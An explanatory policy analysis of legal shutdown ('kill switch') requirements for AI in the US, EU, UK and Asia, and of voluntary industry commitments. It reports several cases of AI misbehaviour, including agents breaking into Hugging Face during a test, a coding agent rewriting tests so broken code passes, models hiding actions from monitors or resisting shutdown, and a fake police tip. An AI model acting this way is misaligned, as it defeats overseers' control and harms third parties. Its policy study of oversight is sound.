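The case of "terminator" seeds went very differently. In March 1998, the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, an American cotton-seed company, received a patent on a way to make crops produce sterile seeds. Farmers could grow and sell the crop, but seeds saved from it would not germinate. The technology was in a sense a built-in shutdown mechanism. Supporters pointed out that it could keep genetically modified plants from reproducing in the wild, one of the public's main fears about them.

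It also meant farmers would have to buy new seed every year. A Canadian campaign group, the Rural Advancement Foundation International, named the technology "terminator" and argued that it threatened more than a billion people who depended on saved seed. Farmers in India protested. Monsanto, which had agreed to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised in October 1999 not to commercialise sterile seeds. The following year, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, recommended against field trials until researchers had better evidence. No company has ever sold the seeds.

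Critics raised doubts about safety, such as the risk that pollen might carry the trait into a neighbour's field and make some of the neighbour's seeds sterile. But much of the anger was about power. The company would have control and profit from it, while farmers would bear the cost. The safeguard had created a danger that many people considered worse than the one it was meant to prevent.

The seed case shows that built-in containment can fail to win acceptance and can even provoke opposition, but not how likely that is for AI. Genetically modified crops were already controversial, and Delta and Pine Land wanted sterile seeds largely to protect its sales, whereas AI companies would gain little commercially from a legally required switch. A closer parallel would be a switch that a company could use to cut off customers who had come to depend on its model, or that a government could use against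 a company it disliked. Respondents to the AI Policy Institute's off-switch question were not told who would hold the switch, and some of the 86 per cent might have answered differently if they had been.

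## Shutdown requirements in United States law and politics

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of frontier models to install a shutdown mechanism. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Both houses of the legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a shutdown requirement either, although members of both parties had written one.

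### California's "full shutdown"

Under SB 1047, a developer needed a shutdown mechanism before it started training a model. The final text defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model also needed a way to shut off the machines their customers used.

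The developer had to write a safety protocol that included the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The developer also had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. If a dangerous model was helping to run a power grid, the developer would have had to weigh the danger of leaving it on against the danger of shutting it down, with no rule for deciding which mattered more. State officials could not order a shutdown themselves, though the attorney general could sue.

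Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not comply with the shutdown requirement. The bill as introduced defined a shutdown as covering all copies of a model, and all models derived from it, on any computer in "a person's" custody or control. Critics took this to mean that developers must be able to shut down copies that strangers had downloaded. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that a kill switch would devastate open-source work because programmers would hesitate to build on something that might be deleted.

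Li's objection did not apply to the final text, which limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. Wiener had made the requirement possible to obey, but only by exempting the copies that are hardest to stop. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, still opposed the bill, partly because a developer could have been liable for harm done with modified versions of its model.

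Other companies had broader complaints. OpenAI argued that the bill would drive engineers out of California and that rules on catastrophic risk should come from Congress. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, got some of them, and then told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom's veto message objected to how the bill selected models and did not criticise the shutdown requirement. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed somewhere risky, and so imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions. The veto is therefore poor evidence that a shutdown requirement is politically unacceptable.

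### What California and New York kept

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and other experts to recommend a different approach. They emphasised transparency, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed their advice. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing whistleblowers.

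SB 53 does not require a shutdown mechanism. A developer must describe how it would respond to a serious incident, and its plan might well include shutting the model down, but the law also allows plans that omit this. The law instead requires developers to report certain failures of control. For example, a developer must tell the state if it loses control of a model and someone is hurt or killed. It must also report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

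Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Like California's law, the act does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

Both states thus kept the paperwork requirements that accompanied the shutdown mechanism but left out the mechanism itself. Reporting helps officials notice a danger, which matters if detection is the main problem. But neither law gives officials who receive a report a dedicated power to order the model shut down.

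### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill from Lieu and Moran, would create that power. The draft text applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to outsiders through an interface or hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

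Read literally, the revenue test leaves out the newest models. Suppose a company released its first large model in March 2027 and earned $5 billion from it by December. Because the model earned nothing in 2026, the company would not have to be able to shut it down until January 2028. A regulator could reduce the problem for established companies by treating a whole line of models as one technology. Officials would have a chance to fix this, since the bill gives the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to update the definitions and requires it to revisit them every year.

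The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and "shut down" the technology. Unlike SB 1047, which was clearer, the bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that companies would also have to be able to reduce a model's computing power and disable individual capabilities. The bill only requires the department to consider mandating these gentler measures, and to consider the risk that they would disrupt critical infrastructure. The department could decide to require only the blunter measures.

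### When officials could order a stop

The Homeland Security secretary could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. An incident could also qualify without causing any harm if someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or if the system hid its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.

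The remaining trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are serious, such as a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights. But the definition also seems to include a coding agent that was told to fix a program but rewrote the tests so that the broken program passed. Companies might have to report many such episodes. An order must be proportionate to the incident, which should prevent officials from shutting down a model over a trivial one.

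The House "kill switch" bill allows an order only after an incident has happened, although POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a power over models that the government "deems too dangerous". If testers found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but nobody had yet used it that way, the secretary would have no obvious ground for an order.

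The bill sets a timetable for most of what follows.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| The company carries out an order | "As soon as practicable" |
| The company asks the secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| The secretary decides | 5 days after the request; silence counts as refusal |
| The company goes to the federal appeals court in Washington | 60 days after the order |

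The order would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered it, so a company that asked at the last moment might wait a week for an answer with its model switched off. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one. Customers would receive notice of the order where practicable, but only the company could appeal it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about business continuity for firms that rely on a model.

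The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, then confirm that it had complied. Preserving the weights would help an investigation and make a mistaken order easier to undo, but it also means the order would suspend a dangerous model without deleting it.

### Fines, defects and drills

A company without the required capabilities would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day. Either fine would be ruinous for a company that only just met the revenue test, which would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model. But a company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day. If its running costs were low enough, it could pay $20 million a day and still profit from ignoring an order. The department could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene,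 and a court order is probably the stronger threat to a company of that size.

One clause could weaken the requirement considerably. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a fault found during routine maintenance. But if the company discovers the fault only when an official orders a shutdown and the mechanism fails, it could argue that it has 30 days to make the repair.

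The bill does not require anyone to test the mechanism in advance. A company must "maintain a technical capability", and federal officials would audit the company after it confirmed that it had carried out an order. The department could require drills in its rules but would not have to. Drill results might not reassure the public anyway, because under the bill, freedom-of-information laws would not cover non-public information that companies submit.

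The bill would fine developers for breaching the duties it sets out. A company that kept a working shutdown switch and obeyed every order would owe nothing under the bill to people its model had already injured. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* reports that the bill would make developers legally responsible for harm caused by their software, but the text contains no such provision.

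### Would it have applied to Hugging Face?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu cited the break-in as a reason for the bill, and supporters made the same connection. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, which announced the endorsement of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the bill as coming soon after the incident. But the published draft is time-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters could not have written it in response to what OpenAI revealed. The text also fits the incident badly.

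The main problem is that an event counts as a covered incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI said the break-in happened during an internal evaluation of its models' hacking skills, which prompted them to pursue advanced exploitation. At least one of the models was unreleased.

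OpenAI's lawyers could therefore argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents inside another company's computers had left any such environment. The government's reading of "red-teaming" seems better. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, so the outcome would be uncertain when officials needed a quick answer.

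Broadband Breakfast lists whether the bill would cover such an incident among the things to watch as it proceeds, and notes that covered systems are those offered to third parties. DW goes further and states that the mechanism would not stop a product in testing. That may be right about the government's power to give orders, but the testing exclusion does not apply to the duty to have a switch. If a company already qualifies because of its commercial models, its duty to be able to stop "a covered technology" might well extend to an unreleased one. OpenAI would then have needed the means to stop the agents, even if no official could have ordered it to use them.

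Excluding tests makes sense because developers deliberately put models in situations where they might resist shutdown, and they learn a lot when one does. If every such result were a reportable incident and a possible ground for a federal order, some companies would run fewer tests. California's SB 53 has a narrower exemption. Its rule on deceptive models exempts only evaluations designed to elicit deception. Lieu and Moran could similarly exempt whatever stays inside the test environment and treat an escape as an incident, however the test began.

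Even with that change, the bill would have been of limited use in July. The secretary can send an order only to a company that has been identified, and during the attack Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible.

The bill that Giella calls the Stop Rogue AI Act targets this gap more directly. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it in the House. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for tracking AI agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time, and letting people grant and revoke their access. Gottheimer complained that agents were operating unchecked in networks where "nobody can see them or verify who built them". The institute is not a regulator, so companies could ignore its standards unless another law or a contract made them binding. An agent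 that had escaped its developer's control might also carry no identification.

### A switch for companies to use

Kennedy's Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would let the companies decide when to use the switch. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," he said, as FOX 13 Seattle reported in October. That removes the worry about officials misusing the power, but it relies on the companies to act when a shutdown would lose them revenue.

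On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips committee work and debate but fails if a single senator objects. Paul objected. Anews reported that he feared an open-ended mandate could cover search engines as well as medical software. The next day he told reporters that the Senate should not try to regulate "an entire industry" in a single day, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He wanted lawmakers to hear from the people involved and debate how regulation should work.

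Paul's question about doctors is easier to answer for the House bill, whose thresholds would exclude any medical practice but not necessarily a large search engine. A company that earns $500 million a year by selling access to its own product would have to comply if the product incorporates a covered model, even one trained by another company. His procedural complaint is stronger, since a requirement with this many unresolved details would benefit from hearings.

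One senator's objection does not show how the other 99 would have voted, but Kennedy was pessimistic about his party. "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything that I can say," he told Fox News. The New York Sun quoted his complaint that lawmakers would never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts" to deal with the problem. He may have chosen his procedure because he thought only a short bill with no federal power in it might pass.

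### Bans, certification and voluntary promises

Other members of Congress wanted much more than a shutdown mechanism. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas sponsor the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, which would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. According to Sanders, the bill would also ban systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands".

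The Lieu–Moran bill, the Kill Switch Act, would let a company build a system that can defeat a shutdown and let officials intervene if the system does so outside a test, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit building it. Sanders treats obedience to a shutdown command as one of several conditions for a system to be legal, so a switch would not by itself justify development. His approach would also depend heavily on testing, because a regulator would need to find a system's ability to defeat a shutdown before the system used it.

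Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, proposed certification of new models, liability and criminal penalties for companies, and a new federal agency (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Democratic Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*).

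In September, the proposal with the best chance of passing came from Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and two Republicans, Ted Cruz of Texas and Senate Majority Leader John Thune. Gold's sources called it the only viable option before 2027. Cruz said it addressed catastrophic biological or nuclear risks and did not mention a shutdown switch. By the end of the month, the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

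The Trump administration preferred voluntary commitments. Its executive order ruling out mandatory licensing left companies free to release a model without federal approval. DW reported in July that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Samsung had agreed to show new AI tools to the authorities before releasing them. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). A company's internal controls might include a shutdown mechanism, but because the accord is voluntary, the company could remove it without breaking the law.

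The administration also had a diplomatic reason to dislike talk of kill switches. In June it had used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, which cut off access for everyone. POLITICO cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio then asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. The day after that report, Lieu introduced a bill with "kill switch" in its title. He cited the recent restrictions as one reason for the bill and argued that officials needed "clear authority and process". Because the administration could already restrict models through export controls, it might have seen less need for a statute that gave companies a right of appeal.

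### From October to early December

On 9 October, Anthropic published a report on unintended behaviour by its Claude models, which had included sending a fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The company said the real-world impact was minimal. FOX 13 Seattle reported that the episode gave new momentum to efforts in Congress, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had endorsed human-controlled kill switches for AI agents. Bill Gates, a former Microsoft chief executive, told Politico that a kill switch was "not enough".

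Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Crowell & Moring reported an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Steinhauser told Giella that voters had sent "an overwhelming message rejecting Big Tech" and hoped Democrats would pass the AI Kill Switch Act.

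The election results offer less support for a switch than he suggests. The exit poll grouped AI with data centres, and voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, whose neighbours object to noise, electricity prices and water use. Someone who voted for those reasons may have no opinion about shutdown mechanisms. Technical outages in November renewed calls for kill switches, but the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said an investigation had found no cyberattack.

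Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass his bill in the lame-duck session. On 18 November, House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the fourth-ranking post in their leadership. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, he will have to reintroduce it.

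Moran, his Republican co-sponsor, became one of three chairs of the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to help write AI bills and to assess what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions. They also describe a proposal from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. This power might let officials act before an incident, which the Kill Switch Act would not.

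The new Democratic majorities make hearings and a House vote more likely, but Democrats can't enact a contested bill alone. They would need four Senate Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost the elections. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need 31 votes beyond their own in the House and 11 in the Senate. A shutdown bill with Republican sponsors has a better chance of avoiding a veto than most of the Democrats' agenda.

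A separate dispute over state laws could slow these efforts. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would prevent states from adding new obligations on developers in areas such as incident reporting and outside audits. Trahan has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws, but Obernolte has not agreed. The Kill Switch Act contains no such limit on the states. Lieu says he would reject a federal standard that barred stricter state laws, so he would probably not support a compromise that weakened state powers in exchange for a national shutdown requirement.

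### A licence, a minimum or a substitute

Apart from the temporary restrictions on particular models, companies can already train and release a frontier model without federal approval. The Kill Switch Act would add a duty without changing that, and no bill in this group would give a company permission to build something because it had a switch. The bill's supporters are the ones who use the language of permission. Moran and Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, both assume that development will continue. Moran says AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", and Carson told Roll Call that the bill would help people keep both hands on the wheel and "a foot ready at the brake".

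Lieu appears to see a switch as a minimum, since he is also drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill". Steinhauser similarly wants Congress to pass the AI Incident Reporting Act alongside the Kill Switch Act. Wiener took the same view in 2024, when he proposed a shutdown requirement as one of several duties. California later passed many of the other duties without it, which suggests that legislators there considered it dispensable.

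Kennedy comes closest to offering a switch as a substitute for other regulation. He proposed it on its own, to a caucus that he thought would accept nothing else, and let the companies decide whether to use it. He may well favour other rules too. But if Congress passed only his bill, it could tell voters it had dealt with rogue AI, and the senators who did not want regulation would have a reason to stop there. Passing Lieu's bill without his testing bill would carry the same risk.

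## Shutdown requirements in Europe, Asia and international commitments

Several governments outside the United States have passed shutdown rules, usually as one clause in a much longer law. Most of these clauses require less than they seem to. Some let officials suspend a company's service but leave the model behind it running. One requires companies to use a shutdown mechanism but doesn't require anyone to install it. The best known, the European Union's "stop" button requirement, does not apply yet.

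### The European "stop" button

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems largely by their use. A system used to screen job applicants, for example, is high-risk. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider of a high-risk system, normally the company that developed it, to let human overseers interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

As Perez points out, the Act does not define a safe state or explain how to reach one. This hardly matters for recruitment software, but it could for software that helps run a power grid, where an abrupt stop may be dangerous. A recital, which is an explanatory passage with no binding force, adds that a system should have built-in constraints it cannot override. This is about as close as the Act comes to addressing whether a system would prevent people from stopping it.

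Article 26(5) places a separate duty on the deployer, the Act's term for the business or public body that uses the system. Suppose a hospital uses a high-risk program to decide which emergency patients to see first. A nurse assigned to oversee the program can press the stop button. The hospital must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority if it has reason to think the program may be dangerous even when used as the provider instructs. Other hospitals can keep using it until they have doubts of their own, or until the provider or the authority intervenes.

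National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and must set a deadline of no more than fifteen working days. They can also act against a system that complies with the rules but still endangers people. But no official has power over the stop button, and nobody has to confirm that a system has stopped running. Providers have up to fifteen days to report a serious incident, or ten if someone has died. These deadlines may suit a biased recruitment program, but an AI agent breaking into computers could do most of its damage before the authority reads the report.

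The duty to build in a stop can also pass to a company that is poorly placed to carry it out. A retailer that puts its own name on a high-risk system developed by someone else becomes the provider. The original developer may still run the underlying model, but owes the retailer only cooperation, information and reasonable technical access. Perez notes that the Act requires this help mainly for proving that the system complies with the rules, and contains no provision on helping to stop it.

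None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The stop requirement was due to take effect for systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment, on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until those dates, European law will not require a stop button, though many providers probably already have some way of halting their systems.

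### Europe's power over general-purpose models

A frontier model is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. The Article 14 duty arises only when someone builds a high-risk system with the model, and it falls on that system's provider. For the model itself, the Act relies on the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can request under Article 93(1)(c) that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

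A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the word "request" is misleading. For a company with revenue of $40 billion a year, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. Under the US Kill Switch Act, the same company would have to defy an emergency order for sixty days before its fines reached that level.

The Commission's power covers the model's presence on the European market. A developer could comply by cutting off its European customers, then keep running the model internally and selling it elsewhere. The power would not have helped against the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test.

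Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, which comes closer to treating shutdown as part of a model's design. The code lists loss of control among the risks signatories must assess, and describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Signatories promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if they find its risks unacceptable, but they make that finding themselves. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger and found it in most of the laws he studied. The deployer's duty to suspend has a similar weakness, because the deployer depends on instructions the provider wrote.

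### Britain's last-resort amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, made the most detailed shutdown proposal outside the United States. His new clause, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have allowed regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru MP and an independent co-sponsored it.

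A minister could have used the powers only in an emergency that met three conditions. There had to be reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister could have acted before a catastrophe happened, but, as under the US Kill Switch Act, a dangerous capability alone would not have been enough. The AI system also had to be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, which would probably have excluded agents in a developer's internal tests.

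Sobel's clause was unusually thorough about preparation. It would have required data-centre operators to have the equipment to carry out a shutdown and a secure channel for receiving the minister's instructions, and to test both in regular exercises. Failing to comply would have been a crime.

It was equally unusual in setting out what had to happen after a shutdown. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. A data centre's operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before the centre could reopen.

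The protection for operators was less complete. If ministers suspected an offence and closed the premises or turned off the systems themselves, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. The clause did not mention this remedy for the original shutdown order, so an operator that obeyed the order might have had a weaker claim than one that ministers had to shut down themselves.

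The House of Commons considered the clause among many others on 16 June, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Several MPs who spoke that day were more worried about kill switches under foreign control. One Labour MP said that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, and that these switches could have disabled their public transport.

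In early September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, so the bill had evidently arrived there without Sobel's clause. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported that he called the power a "vital safety net". The government rejected the idea on 11 September. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), adding that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere.

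The government's argument shows only that the power would have had limited reach, and Clement-Jones did not need to claim otherwise. A British minister could not stop a model running in Virginia, but could stop one running in a British data centre, or at least disconnect it from the hospital or power company using it. The power could therefore still have been useful in an emergency at home.

Another objection is that shutting down a data centre is a blunt response. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, and that shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. He would rather companies knew which passwords and networks each agent could use, so they could revoke its access. Sobel's clause partly met this objection,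 because it would have let a minister order the shutdown of a single AI system. But to do that quickly, the data-centre operator would have needed to know which of its machines were running the system.

The government focused instead on learning about incidents. On 12 October, it announced that it would explore strengthening the bill and look at how organisations could report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI and data research body, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

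A week later, the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported. The amendment may have been stronger than Polo expected. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) objected that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and punish those that refused. Neither account mentions a power to shut anything down. Britain thus seems to have made much the same choice as California, which kept the duty to report incidents but left out a shutdown requirement.

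### South Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has had an emergency shutdown provision since 2020. The head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate the emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Officials can therefore act before anyone is hurt, which they could not generally do under the US Kill Switch Act.

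But nobody has to install the mechanism. The science minister may list emergency shutdown among the minimum protective measures for AI and other intelligent systems and recommend that companies adopt it. If a company ignored the recommendation and then received an urgent request, it could truthfully reply that it had no mechanism to activate. It is unclear whether that would count as good cause.

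Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government, without a dedicated organisation, could work in an emergency. Spreading it has some merit, since the health ministry would probably understand a failing medical system better than a central AI office would. But two agencies could make conflicting requests, or each could wait for the other to act.

Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does little to fill the gap. Operators must monitor and respond to safety accidents, and the science minister can order a company to end a violation after an investigation. The law mentions the emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it, although Korea had given officials the power to request a shutdown more than five years earlier.

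Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension, a recall or a new assessment when necessary. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of shutdown duties in any national law he examined.

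Oddly, the Vietnamese law lets the authorities act earlier against old AI systems than against new ones. Systems that were already running when the law took effect have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authorities can ask for such a system to be suspended if they determine that it risks causing serious harm. For newer systems, they generally have to wait for an incident. The power to act earlier against old systems seems likely to lapse once the transition period ends.

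China's rules grew out of its control of online information. Under measures from 2023, a company that finds its generative AI service producing illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem, for instance by retraining the model. Regulators can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Under a technical document used to assess such services, companies are to cut off a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day, though the system keeps running.

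A second set of measures, in force since July 2026, covers AI services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop the service, and keep the relevant records. This is closer to an emergency shutdown, though it still concerns a service offered to the public. In May 2026, the Chinese standards committee published non-binding guidelines that recommend "emergency intervention mechanisms" for AI more generally.

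| Instrument | Who must be able to stop it | Who may order a stop | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The provider builds in the stop; the deployer's staff use it | National authorities can order withdrawal or recall, but cannot operate the stop | The deployer notifies the provider or distributor and the authority |
| EU, general-purpose models | No specific duty | The Commission, for the European market | A fine if the provider refuses |
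| South Korea, 2020 provision | Nobody; the minister may recommend a mechanism | The head of any central agency | Not specified |
| Vietnam | Developers and providers, after a serious incident | State agencies | Notification; agencies may require a new assessment |
| China, human-like services | The provider, if it finds a major security threat | Regulators, if the provider refuses to correct a problem | The provider keeps records |
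| UK amendment (rejected) | Data-centre operators | A minister | A report to Parliament; an incident report and fixes before reopening |

### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Some news reports at the time said they had agreed to a "kill switch". According to Perez, they committed to delaying or withholding the development or deployment of a model, and the commitment is not legally binding.

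A company could keep the Seoul promise to withhold dangerous models without having any shutdown mechanism. It could also have an excellent mechanism and still break the promise by releasing a model that its own tests had shown to be too dangerous. The promise is stricter than a kill switch in one respect, because it applies before the public is exposed to the risk. But it doesn't help if a running model turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested.

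The companies' own safety policies have the same gap. Google DeepMind's framework calls for withholding deployment when the risk is unacceptable, but has no procedure for a model already in use. Anthropic's policy commits it to delay development and deployment as needed in two of the policy's three scenarios for what competitors might do. OpenAI's policy commits it to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" capability level until the company has specified strong enough safeguards.

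OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 shows how narrow such a halt can be. The company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued. That may have been a sensible response to an uncertain result, but people who read in 2024 that the industry had agreed to a kill switch would probably have expected something more drastic.

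Microsoft's 2022 responsible AI standard is more practical about systems already in use. Developers must describe how they would return to an earlier version and turn features off, including how long each change takes to reach every user. They must also make sure that overseers know when and how to interrupt a system. But Perez finds that neither this standard nor the other three companies' policies require developers to build a way to interrupt a system.

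### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Perez compared these laws and policies with others in a survey of forty instruments, which he revised in October 2026. He included national, regional and international instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, as well as technical standards and company policies. He left out older kinds of law that now also cover AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only prohibit particular outputs, such as deepfakes. He does not claim to cover every country.

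Seven of the forty contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU's AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts, Vietnam's law, and a Californian law that requires companies to revoke a customer's licence if the customer disables the labelling of AI-generated content. Perez counted generously in places. Korea's newer law, for example, qualifies because an order to end a violation might require a company to stop providing its system.

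The figure of seven in forty understates how often lawmakers include a binding stop in general rules for AI. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which address much the same problem in much the same way. Another twelve are international texts, technical standards and company policies, most of which are voluntary and could hardly contain a binding requirement. The other fifteen are national and regional instruments, and seven of them, almost half, require a stop of some kind.

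However, the measures they include are usually weak. Only three of the seven provide for stopping a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, Korea's 2020 provision and Vietnam's law. The others suspend a service, withdraw a licence or halt a flow of information. Of the three, only Vietnam's is both in force and binding on companies, since the EU's stop requirement does not apply yet and Korea's shutdown mechanism is optional.

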